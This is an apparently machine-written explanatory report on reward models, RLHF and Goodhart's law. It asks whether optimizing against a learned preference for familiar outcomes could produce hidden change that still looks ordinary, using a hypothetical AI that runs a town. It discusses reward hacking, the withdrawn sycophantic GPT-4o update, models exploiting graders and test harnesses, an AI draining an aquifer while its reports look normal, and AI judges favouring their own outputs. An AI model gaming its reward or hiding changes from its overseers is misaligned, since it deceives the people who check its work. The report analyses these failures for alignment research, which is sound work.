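# Optimizing AI against a learned preference for the familiar: when outcomes only look normal

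## Why reward the familiar, and what optimization does to a score

A reward model is a neural network that gives a single score to each output of an AI system. Developers train it on people's judgments of which outputs are better, then use its scores to train a second system, usually a language model, to produce higher-scoring outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The scores reproduce the preferences of the people who judged the outputs, including a preference for the familiar. When two texts are equally correct, people tend to prefer the more typical one.

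Rewarding familiar outcomes could make an AI safer by encouraging it to leave the world much as it is, but a reward model scores only what it receives, which may be a small part of what the AI has done. Strong optimization against a score also often produces high scores without the results people wanted.

In a hypothetical town, an AI runs the water supply, the buses, refuse collection and the clinic's appointments. Raters judge its work from a weekly digest of some pages of reports and a few minutes of video, without walking the streets or reading the meters themselves.

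### From comparisons to a score

To build a reward model for the town, a developer shows raters two digests at a time and records which week they would prefer for the town. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on training language models, Nathan Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on such comparisons and collects ratings out of five or ten as a supplement. Comparing is also easier than writing, because someone who couldn't produce a good answer can often still pick the better of two.

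The usual statistical model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each option has a score, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the network until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −ln P(chosen over rejected), so it is 0.31 when the digest that the rater chose leads by one point and 1.31 when the other digest does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward. The network is normally a language model with one extra layer that outputs a number. For *Nemotron-Cascade*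 (2025), a family of reasoning models, the developers started from a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained it on the preference data for one pass, and used the resulting score as a proxy for quality.

The score can only be a proxy. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* that scores of 3 and 2 predict exactly the same choices as scores of 103 and 102, so a high score doesn't measure how well the town is doing. The score also combines everything that sways a rater, including whether the buses ran, whether the prose was clear and whether the video was reassuring. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that one number can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet several consistency conditions. Lambert thinks the preferences in human feedback meet essentially none of them. These preferences drift during the labeling, depend on how someone frames the choice, and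 in complicated cases can run in circles, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

### From a score to a policy

Researchers call the system in training a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each thing the system might do or write. Training raises the probability of whatever the reward model scores highly. Most training methods that use a reward model also penalize the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually the same system before reward training began.

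Measuring that drift takes two definitions. The log-likelihood of an output is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives it. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, heads has a log-likelihood of ln 0.9, about −0.11, and tails one of ln 0.1, about −2.30. The closer to zero, the more familiar the output is by that model's lights. KL divergence compares two whole distributions, P and Q. Draw outcomes from P, subtract each outcome's log-likelihood under Q from its log-likelihood under P, and take the average. With the 90% coin as P and a fair coin as Q, this comes to

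0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats,

the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten flips make 3.7 nats. Swap the coins and the answer is 0.51, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

The policy then maximizes its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, shows that the best policy for this objective multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the reference model finds two outputs equally likely and the reward model scores one of them half a point higher, the best policy at β = 1 makes the higher-scoring output 1.6 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.05, the setting Lambert gives for one open training library, it makes that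 output about 22,000 times as likely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) concludes that errors which look minor when the reward model is learning can become large once a policy optimizes against it. Several 2026 training recipes for AI agents drop the penalty. Lambert connects this change to rewards that a program can verify, which are much less prone to this kind of failure than reward models are.

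A KL penalty is itself a preference for the familiar, since it penalizes the policy for outputs to which the reference model assigns low probability. But it limits changes in the policy's behavior, not in the state of the town, and one unusual instruction to a pumping station may change the town considerably.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody leans on it for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several mechanisms behind the collapse. In regressional Goodhart, the score is the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects the highest scores also selects the most flattering noise. In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes into a region where the relation between score and goal, sound enough among ordinary cases, no longer holds. In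 adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals brings about the collapse, for instance by acting on its knowledge of which measure someone else will use. (They also describe a causal form, in which intervening on the measure cuts its connection to the goal.)

In the town, regressional Goodhart would mean selecting weeks whose digests happened to read well. Extremal Goodhart would mean producing digests unlike any that raters compared. Adversarial Goodhart would require an AI that takes into account what the cameras show when it plans.

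*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the harm from optimizing a measure depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, and in particular on how often that gap is very large. Further optimization is useless for the goal in the weak version of the law and harmful in the strong version, which is more likely when the gap has a long-tailed distribution. The weak version probably doesn't fit a town's digest, because some of the things the digest leaves out, such as the safety of the water, can go extremely wrong.

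Researchers call it over-optimization when the proxy score keeps rising while the true goal gets worse. It differs from overfitting because the score may also rise on new examples. OpenAI encountered this in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it three days later because the model would validate nearly anything users told it. Lambert's *Lecture 9* relays OpenAI's explanation that a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the other rewards in training. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and users in comparison tests preferred it. Expert testers said it felt off, but none of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy.

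That case did not require scheming. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton traced how true quality peaks and then falls. They considered their models too weak for adversarial Goodhart and warned that their curves might break down for more capable ones. Lambert describes present-day models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task, which supports their caution.

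### The case for familiar outcomes

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, observes that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and that optimizing too hard produces atypical ones. Rewarding the familiar can therefore seem like part of the solution.

One reason to reward the familiar is that people have tested their judgments of good and bad on ordinary cases and hardly at all on strange ones. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, a 2018 essay, Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for several stops and then end on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. But taken to its limit, each view leads to a world that horrifies the other's adherents and often its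 own. Raters who agree about every week the town has had may therefore disagree wildly about a week unlike any of them, or agree and be wrong. People can still judge unfamiliar outcomes, since explicit reasoning has served them well in circumstances far from those of their ancestors, but those judgments have been tested the least.

The other reason to reward the familiar comes from Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), who argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that the present state of a place where people live is already optimized for what they want. In their example, Alice tells her household robot to go to a door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. The robot can still infer that the vase matters, because Alice has been walking around the room for some time, relatively few ways of doing so would have spared the vase, and the vase is still intact. Their algorithm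 makes this inference systematically by simulating the histories that might have led to the observed state and looking for the reward function for Alice that makes that state most probable.

The present state of the world is evidence of what people want, but what they want often includes motion, upkeep and replacement, so keeping everything as it is can go against their wishes. Shah and colleagues compared their algorithm with a robot that was penalized only for departures from the starting state, as described by a list of features. In a room with a toy train running on a track, that robot immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays still. Breakage was also on the list, but evidently counted for less than the train's continued motion. In another room, the train needed a fresh battery to keep running. When the instructions mentioned only the door, the penalized robot left the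 batteries alone and the train ran down, whereas the robot that had inferred Alice's wishes replaced the battery.

Inference also misses some preferences. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would take, her behavior gave no evidence about it, and the inferring robot smashed it, while the robot with the penalty went around. The inferring robot also avoided the vase when it was unsure where Alice had started, since some of the histories it then considered passed the vase. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it's there in spite of human action, so the algorithm would not infer that preference. A plain preference for the way things are covers such cases, provided that someone has included oxygen among the features. The experiments used tiny grid worlds with known dynamics and hand-written features. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*,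 Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) learned the features instead and recovered particular movement skills from a single state in a physics simulator. This is progress, but still far from handling something as complex as a town.

### The charge of status quo bias

Critics will say that raters who prefer the familiar are just biased. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In one study they cite, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who had very reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% chose to keep their unreliable service and 5.8% chose the first group's service.

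Under their reversal test, someone who thinks it would be bad both to increase and to decrease some quantity should explain why its present value cannot be improved on. If they have no good explanation, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Raters who mark down both digests with more buses and digests with fewer would need to justify doing so. Bostrom and Ord allow several kinds of justification, including that evolution may already have tuned the quantity, that the change itself may cost too much, or that the possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that they overlook another kind, and that their test is useful in fewer circumstances than they suppose. The argument of Shah and colleagues offers a justification of the first kind, except that people rather than evolution have done the tuning. If residents have been adjusting the bus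 timetable for decades, it may well be near a local optimum. This justification doesn't apply to the town's groundwater, which nobody has been adjusting in that way.

The charge is a serious objection to using familiarity as a standard of what is good, but a much weaker one to using it as a precaution. Someone can accept that the town could be far better and still not want a powerful optimizer to remake it based on a learned score. But this defense assumes that rewarding the familiar keeps the town close to how it is now.

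### What "familiar" can mean

Three properties of an outcome are easy to confuse here. The outcome may be close to present conditions, meaning the actual state of the world before the AI acts, including everything raters do not see. It may look ordinary to raters. It may also have a high familiarity score, which is the part of the reward model's score that rises as something resembles what raters often see or what is common in the training data.

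In an uneventful year these go together, which is why people confuse them. They can also come apart in every direction:

| A week in the town | Close to present conditions? | Looks ordinary to raters? | High familiarity score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing much happens, and the digest reports it plainly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing much happens, but the cameras catch a street carnival | Yes | No | No |
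| Taps run and streets are clean, while the AI drains the aquifer under the town | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing much happens, and the digest repeats one stock phrase for forty pages | Yes | No | Possibly |

The failure in the last row has precedent. Lambert lists repeating rare tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model works with) among the ways policies have gained reward by exploiting quirks in a reward model's training. A person would notice forty pages of such repetition immediately. The drained aquifer is harder to detect, because no sign of it reaches the reward model or the raters. In this report, a departure from present conditions is "visible" if it affects the score and "hidden" if it does not. A falling water table is hidden as long as the digest omits it.

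Optimization pressure acts only on the score. An AI that gains from familiar-looking digests has a reason to avoid visible change, but the score gives it no reason to avoid hidden change. It may even have a reason to cause hidden change, for example if draining the aquifer keeps the taps running on camera. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that an optimized policy can alter the comparisons that later training relies on, so the raters' evidence does not stay fixed either.

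When an AI optimizes strongly against a reward model that favors the familiar, does the world stay close to present conditions, or does it become very different while still looking ordinary to the people who check? No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, by optimizing hard against a learned familiarity score for whole states of the world. The nearest evidence comes from text, images, small simulated worlds and theory, and how far each of these applies to something like the town is in dispute.

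## How a preference for the familiar gets into a reward model

A preference for the familiar can enter a reward model through the raters' comparisons or through the language model that developers start from. Raters may pick the more familiar of two options, and training then teaches the reward model to predict those picks. The language model has already learned from its training text which words people commonly write, and it may keep scoring common text higher after it has become a reward model. Researchers have found evidence of both, but nearly all of it concerns how texts are worded rather than what they describe.

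### When two answers are equally correct

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the raters' habit typicality bias and put it into an equation. For a prompt x and an answer y, the score is

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · ln π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness for the task, ln π_ref(y | x) is its log-likelihood under a reference model, α is the weight on that log-likelihood, and ε is noise. Familiarity has no effect on the score if α is zero, but a positive α gives the more probable of two equally useful answers a higher score. The noise depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two answers to the same prompt.

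Zhang and colleagues use as their reference a base model, which is a language model trained to predict text but not trained on human preferences. They treat the log-likelihood it assigns to a text as a proxy for how typical people find that text, because the model has learned from so much human writing.

Estimating α requires pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in familiarity. HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers, comes close to providing such pairs because its raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. They computed each answer's average log-likelihood per token under a base model, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model and found that the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The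 estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. If α were zero, estimates this large would occur less than once in 10^14 tries.

In practice the effect is small. The published figures imply that one standard deviation of the difference between paired answers is about 0.6 nats per token, so the base model assigns the words of one answer roughly 1.8 times the probability of the words of the other. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.57 gives a lead of about a third of a point, which wins about 59% of comparisons. If the same held in the town, raters comparing two equally accurate digests would choose the more conventionally worded one 59% of the time instead of 50%. This preference alone would decide few comparisons, but it always favors the more familiar wording, and Zhang and colleagues blame it for much of the sameness in the answers of trained models.

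Some of the 0.57 may not be bias, because equally correct answers can differ in usefulness. A well-organized answer may be both easier for a base model to predict and more helpful to a reader, in which case raters are right to prefer it. Length could matter too. The later words of a long answer are often easier to predict because more text precedes them, and raters may like long answers for reasons unrelated to typicality. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs in the data and added differences in correctness as a second predictor, they estimated α at 0.46 and 0.49. This makes it less likely that correctness explains the effect, but the analysis doesn't control for organization or length.

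The test also departs from the equation by using the average log-likelihood per token instead of the log-likelihood of the whole answer. This hardly matters for two answers of similar length. It matters more once a system searches for the highest-scoring answer, because every extra token lowers the total but doesn't necessarily lower the average.

The checks on other data are weaker. Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 pairs from each of four more preference datasets and counted how often the preferred answer was the more probable one under five smaller base models. The rate was 4 to 12 percentage points above 50%, and larger base models tended to give higher rates. However, most of these datasets have no separate marks for correctness, so the result may only reflect that good answers are more predictable than bad ones. The preferences in one of the four, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4 rather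 than people.

Zhang and colleagues explain people's preference for the familiar with older psychology and did not test the explanation themselves. In the mere-exposure effect, which Robert Zajonc described in 1968, people come to like things they have encountered often. Work on processing fluency suggests that people judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to read. The availability heuristic, described by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, makes things seem more likely when they are easy to recall. Schema congruity theory predicts that people examine a claim less critically when it fits what they already believe.

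Fluency is mostly about how a text reads, while schema congruity is about what it claims. Log-likelihood doesn't separate the two, because a base model may assign a sentence low probability for either its odd words or its odd content. A positive α is therefore equally compatible with raters who care only about phrasing and with raters who dislike surprising news.

### What the network brings with it

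A reward model should learn typicality bias easily, because it began as a language model, trained mainly to estimate how probable a text is. But that training might make it score common text higher even if the raters had no such bias.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten openly available reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on a public leaderboard. All ten were built from Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 language models. The team recorded how each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for the Llama models and 256,000 for the Gemma models. The team repeated the test with "best" and then "worst" in place of "greatest", and compared the scores with how often each word occurs in written and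 spoken English.

Frequent words scored higher in most of the models. This could happen without a preference for the familiar, because pleasant words are more common in English than unpleasant ones and are good answers to a question about the best thing ever. So Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis, controlling for each word's positive or negative sentiment.

| Question | Models (of 10) that score frequent words higher | The same, after controlling for sentiment |
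|---|---|---|
| "best thing ever" | 10 | 2 |
| "greatest thing ever" | 8 | 5 |
| "worst thing ever" | 7 | 8 |

For "best", sentiment explains nearly all of the effect of frequency. For "worst", controlling for sentiment makes the effect slightly more widespread. The fitting answers to that question are unpleasant words, which are rarer, so sentiment had been hiding some of the effect of frequency. Across all three questions, the control reduces the number of significant results from 25 out of 30 to 15.

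The frequency bias is real but inconsistent, and meaning can easily outweigh it. One Gemma-based model scored "wonder" below "sonder", an obscure word that the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own. One-word answers to strange questions also differ greatly from the paragraphs that reward models normally score.

Christian and colleagues were surprised to find any effect of word frequency, since a reward model should add information about quality that word frequencies don't contain. They suspected that the effect came from the underlying language model. A year later, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that biases do carry over in this way, though for values and not for frequency. The study used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (freedom,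 success, ability) and with communion (love, family, friendship). When the question was about good things, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The original language models showed the same difference in their log-likelihoods before any preference training.

To rule out differences in training data, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical comparisons and settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and leveled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Experiments with a second dataset suggested that closing the gap takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. Another group's Llama and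 Gemma reward models differed strikingly even after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that group used a training method designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings.

These findings show how a reward model could come to favor familiar things. The finished model tends to give higher scores to what its starting model finds probable, and training on tens of thousands of comparisons may not undo this. The findings don't show that reward models favor familiar things in general, since "freedom" and "love" are both common words. A preference for common words probably also comes from the starting model, but neither paper traces it back step by step.

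In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) asked more narrowly whether reward models favor the style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers to 2,400 prompts, they computed how much more probable the answer was under each of ten language models than it typically was under the other nine. This removes what makes an answer probable under every model and leaves what is distinctive of one. The correlations between these differences and the scores of five reward models averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings of language model and reward model.

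Those correlations were positive for some styles and negative for others, so they don't simply reflect a preference for the familiar. Preference data contain many answers written by language models, and a reward model may have learned which models' answers raters tended to prefer.

Fein and colleagues also found that a correction can overshoot. On school mathematics problems, an older reward model picked the correct answer over a wrong one about 50% of the time when the correct answer was concise, and 84% of the time when it was nearly three times as long. Developers of newer models had curated their training data to remove this preference for length. One of those models picked the correct answer 81% of the time when it was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was long. Training a reward model not to prefer the familiar might likewise leave it preferring the unfamiliar.

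### Whether AI judges favor familiar text

Developers often have language models compare responses, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, so the biases of AI raters can end up in reward models too. A well-known one is self-preference, the tendency of AI judges to rate their own outputs too highly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that this is really a preference for the familiar. They drew on 33,000 conversations in which people had voted between two models' answers, and had eight language models act as judges. GPT-4 stood out for agreeing with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other one.

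To find the cause, Wataoka and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher average log-likelihood per token. Low perplexity therefore means that the text is familiar to the model. They could compute it for six of the eight judges. Four of those six favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than the human voters did, and this preference was about the same whether or not the judge had written the answer. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than the voters did. Since a model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for that model, familiarity could produce self-preference even if the model doesn't recognize the answers as its own.

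Two details weaken this explanation. The perplexity analysis excluded GPT-4, the clearest case of self-preference, because the necessary probabilities weren't available. And oasst-pythia-12b, an early open model that was one of the four judges with an excess preference for familiar text, underrated its own answers.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether familiarity explains the bias by comparing outputs that were similarly familiar to the judge, as measured by perplexity. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on separate criteria, such as whether a program passes a particular test. The paper measured how many times more often a judge passed its own failing outputs than those of unrelated models. If familiarity fully explained the bias, this ratio should fall to 1 among similarly familiar outputs. In the most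 familiar quarter of outputs, it was 1.48 for programming and 1.03 for medical conversations. The bias tracked recognition more closely, with a ratio on programming of 1.88 for outputs the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't.

The medical figure is close to zero, and a band containing a quarter of all outputs is wide enough that a judge's own outputs may still be the most familiar ones in it. The programming result therefore makes it unlikely that familiarity is the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it.

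In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the effect of wording by having ten language models choose from sentences that none of them had written. Each model selected 20 story ingredients from a fixed pool of 200 sentences, 30 times, and then all ten judged the resulting 300 selections. Each model still showed recognizable preferences, and a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

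When the judges saw no labels, Chae and colleagues found no self-preference after controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. This result excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same score. With all ten judges, an effect remained, but it lost significance when they let its size vary from judge to judge. When the judges saw labels, selections labelled as the judge's own, correctly or not, scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than selections labelled as another model's.

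Chae and colleagues conclude that familiarity was not a substantial driver here. The part of their argument that relies on labels is good, because a label doesn't change how familiar the sentences are. The other part assumes that a judge's own choices are the most familiar to it, which they inferred from its consistent taste and did not measure. Also, if familiarity works through wording, we would expect self-preference to disappear when the wording stays constant, so that result would not rule familiarity out.

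The dispute is about why AI judges favor their own text. Neither 2026 paper overturns a finding more relevant to reward models, which is that several AI judges overrate familiar text no matter who wrote it. But that finding comes from old models, and current judges may differ.

### Familiar wording and familiar worlds

A report can score well for familiar wording even when the world it describes has changed. Suppose the town's digest has carried the sentence "Water supply normal, no interruptions" every week for ten years. Raters barely notice it, and a base model that had seen past digests would assign it a high probability. If the AI drains the aquifer one week but the taps still run, the digest can carry the same sentence, and it will look just as familiar. By contrast, "Forty goats held up the number 6 bus" would be startling, even if nothing of consequence had changed that week.

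A sentence's probability is summed over all the conditions in which someone would write it. Suppose the aquifer is sound in 98 weeks out of 100 and failing in 2, and the digest carries the same stock sentence in all 100. The sentence then has a probability of 1 and a log-likelihood of 0, while the failing aquifer has a log-likelihood of ln 0.02, about −3.9. Only the sentence's log-likelihood enters the score, so the familiarity term doesn't penalize the failing aquifer. If digests instead reported the failure whenever it occurred, the report would appear in 2 weeks out of 100 and have a log-likelihood of about −3.9. With any positive α, the familiarity term would then lower the report's score relative to the stock sentence's, even though the report is accurate.

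The log-likelihood in the equation depends on the prompt, so a preference for familiar wording can still track the state of the town. If the prompt contained abnormal readings from the wells, a capable reference model would give "Water supply normal" a low likelihood. The preferred wording would then reflect the town's condition, to the extent that the readings captured it. In HelpSteer the prompt is whatever a user asked, but in the town it would include the readings only if someone decided to attach them.

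A base model learns what an ordinary week looks like from text about towns everywhere, so what it rates as familiar may also differ from what is normal in this town. If the buses here have been free since the 1960s, the model may assign a lower probability to a digest that mentions this than to one that mentions fares, and the score would slightly favor an average town over the actual one.

People can prefer familiar outcomes, as did the Californian electricity customers who kept whatever service they had. Raters also read digests for their content, so a reward model may well learn some of that preference. But none of these seven studies measures that preference, because none has people or reward models rate whole states of the world instead of text. An experimenter could measure it by describing the same week in common and in unusual words, doing the same for an altered week, and checking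 whether the change in wording or the change in the week moves the scores more.

The 2025 paper by Christian and colleagues comes nearest, with a comparison between the ten reward models and human rankings from a website called EloEverything. There, 12,515 people had been shown pairs of things, people and concepts and had chosen which of the two they ranked higher, about 1.8 million times in all. The reward models agreed only moderately with the resulting list, with an average rank correlation of 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The average between one reward model and another was 0.55. People ranked the universe first, gravity seventh and breathing around sixteenth. On average the reward models ranked all three at about 320th of some 7,500 entries, which is still near the top. The gap was much larger for electronics, which people ranked 78th and the models ranked almost 4,000th.

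The comparison is rough because the website's users are not a representative sample and they saw pictures. Christian and colleagues suggest that a network that learns about value from language alone may have blind spots about embodied life. Breathing is familiar to everyone, but people seldom write about how good it is. It resembles the oxygen in Shah and colleagues' example, which everyone needs even though nobody's behavior gives a robot a reason to protect it.

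## Why the most familiar-scoring outcome is not an ordinary one

Suppose a reward model favored familiar weeks in the town, not just familiar wording. An AI that maximized the model's score would look for the week that scored as most familiar among those it could bring about. That week might be unlike any the town has had, because the single most likely outcome of a process with many parts is often an extreme one that almost never happens.

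### A hundred tosses of a coin

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and you toss it 100 times, the most likely sequence is 100 heads in a row, because heads is more likely than tails on every toss. That sequence has a probability of 0.6^100, or about 7 in 10^23, so in practice it never happens. Yet it is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. People get around 60 heads because more than 10^28 sequences have exactly 60, and their combined probability is about 8%.

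Information theory calls the sequences that usually come up the typical set. It consists of the sequences whose log-likelihood lies within a chosen margin of the average. That average is the entropy of the process with the sign reversed. This coin has an entropy of 0.673 nats per toss, so a sequence of 100 tosses has an average log-likelihood of −67.3. With a margin of 4.1 nats, the typical set contains every sequence with 50 to 70 heads, and about 97% of attempts land in it. The log-likelihood of 100 heads is −51.1, which is 16 nats above the average and outside the typical set. The mismatch is worse for longer sequences, because the distance from the average grows faster than the usual variation. With 10,000 tosses, the likeliest sequence is 100 times as far above the average, but the usual variation is only 10 times as large.

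A score that keeps rising with log-likelihood therefore pulls an optimizer out of the typical set, toward outcomes that are more probable than normal ones. Rewarding outcomes for having close to the average log-likelihood would remove that pull, but it wouldn't guarantee an ordinary outcome. For example, sixty heads followed by forty tails is in the typical set because the order of the tosses doesn't affect the log-likelihood, but anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a trick.

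A crude model of the town's week has 1,000 independent details, such as whether a given bus is on time, and each goes the usual way 95% of the time. The most likely single week is the one in which every detail goes the usual way, but its probability is only about 5 in 10^23. An ordinary week has around 50 exceptions. Real details aren't independent, since one icy morning delays many buses, so perfectly smooth weeks are less rare than this. But the most likely week would probably still be much smoother than an average one. A score based on log-likelihood treats every exception as a flaw, including burst pipes, which nobody would miss, but also any street parties or residents turning up to complain to the council.

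### Searching for the likeliest output

Researchers in machine translation ran into a version of this problem when they improved their search. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence. To find a probable one, programs commonly used beam search, which extends a small number of partial translations word by word and drops the rest. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced an algorithm that always finds the most probable translation and tested it on 2,169 English sentences, with German as the target language. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Among sentences of more than 40 tokens, this happened almost every time. With a larger and better model, the overall figure was still 25.8%.

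Each additional word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so even an excellent long translation has a tiny probability. The total probability is also divided among many equally good translations. An empty translation can be more probable than any of them because it takes only one improbable step, stopping immediately. Beam search with ten partial translations was useful because it failed to find the likeliest output for 57.7% of the sentences. It never returned an empty translation, and it scored 30.3 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 2.1 for an exact search, which always finds the likeliest output.

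Unlike the coin's probabilities, which are correct, the noticeable chance that a translation model gives a blank output is a mistake, since human translators don't leave sentences blank. Stahlberg and Byrne treat it as an error in the model. They also tried dividing each log-likelihood by the length of the translation, which brought the lengths back to normal. On the part of the test set where they could run this search, the result scored 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. So switching from totals to averages, as Zhang and colleagues also did when they measured typicality bias, stops blank translations from coming out on top but doesn't make the translation with the highest average the best one. These models date from 2019, and later ones may make fewer such mistakes.

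Image models also assign their highest probability density to strange images. A diffusion model produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that interrupts this process partway and then moves toward the region where the model's probability density is highest. It produced blank images when it switched with a lot of noise left, cartoon drawings with a moderate amount, and blurry pictures with little. The training data contained no cartoons. On a dataset of small photographs, none of the 512 regular samples drawn at each noise level had a higher likelihood than these images.

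Plain pictures score highest because they contain little that the model could get wrong. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood, and more blur raised it further. Images that compressed to smaller files had higher likelihoods, with a correlation of 97% across 1,344 images. That figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because Karczewski and colleagues had blurred the images to seven different degrees, which guaranteed a wide range of both quantities. Which image counts as most probable is also partly a matter of convention, because the peak of a density over continuous quantities such as brightness can move if someone measures them on a different scale.

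None of these outputs would fool a rater. People reject a blank picture on sight, and the town's raters would not prefer an empty digest to a full one. A reward model that has learned anything about usefulness will score such outputs low, however familiar they are. It is harder to say how a preference for the familiar affects the choice among acceptable outcomes.

### Sharpening among equally good answers

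Zhang and colleagues answer this with a short derivation. Recall that the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β). In their equation, the reward r is the true usefulness r_true plus the familiarity term α · ln π_ref, apart from noise that cancels. The familiarity term becomes

e^(α · ln π_ref / β) = π_ref^(α/β)

Multiplying this by the π_ref that was already there gives

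π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · e^(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where π* is the best policy and ∝ means "is proportional to". If α is zero, γ is 1, and equally useful answers keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which increases the lead of whichever answer was already the most probable.

Suppose three answers are equally good and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. Raising the probabilities to that power and rescaling gives about 97%, 3% and 0.2%.

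| Penalty strength β | γ | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.57 | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 97% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 12.4 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.001% |

The units here are only illustrative, because 0.57 is an estimate per token, not per answer, and the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on the units. A weaker penalty means stronger optimization, which moves nearly all the probability to one answer even though the reward model's bias stays the same.

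Applying the formula to the coin shows how a modest preference for the familiar produces sequences outside the typical set. If all sequences of tosses are equally good and γ is 6.7, the chance of heads on each toss rises from 60% to about 94%. Sequences of 100 tosses then have around 94 heads, which the original coin would practically never produce.

Usefulness can still outweigh familiarity. With β = 0.1, the third answer would catch up with the first if its true usefulness were about 0.6 points higher, a lead that would win 65% of comparisons between equally familiar answers. Familiarity mostly decides between outcomes that are about equally good, so Zhang and colleagues call it a tie-breaker. Ties are common in tasks with many acceptable outcomes, such as writing a joke about coffee or, perhaps, running a town for a week.

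### Mode collapse

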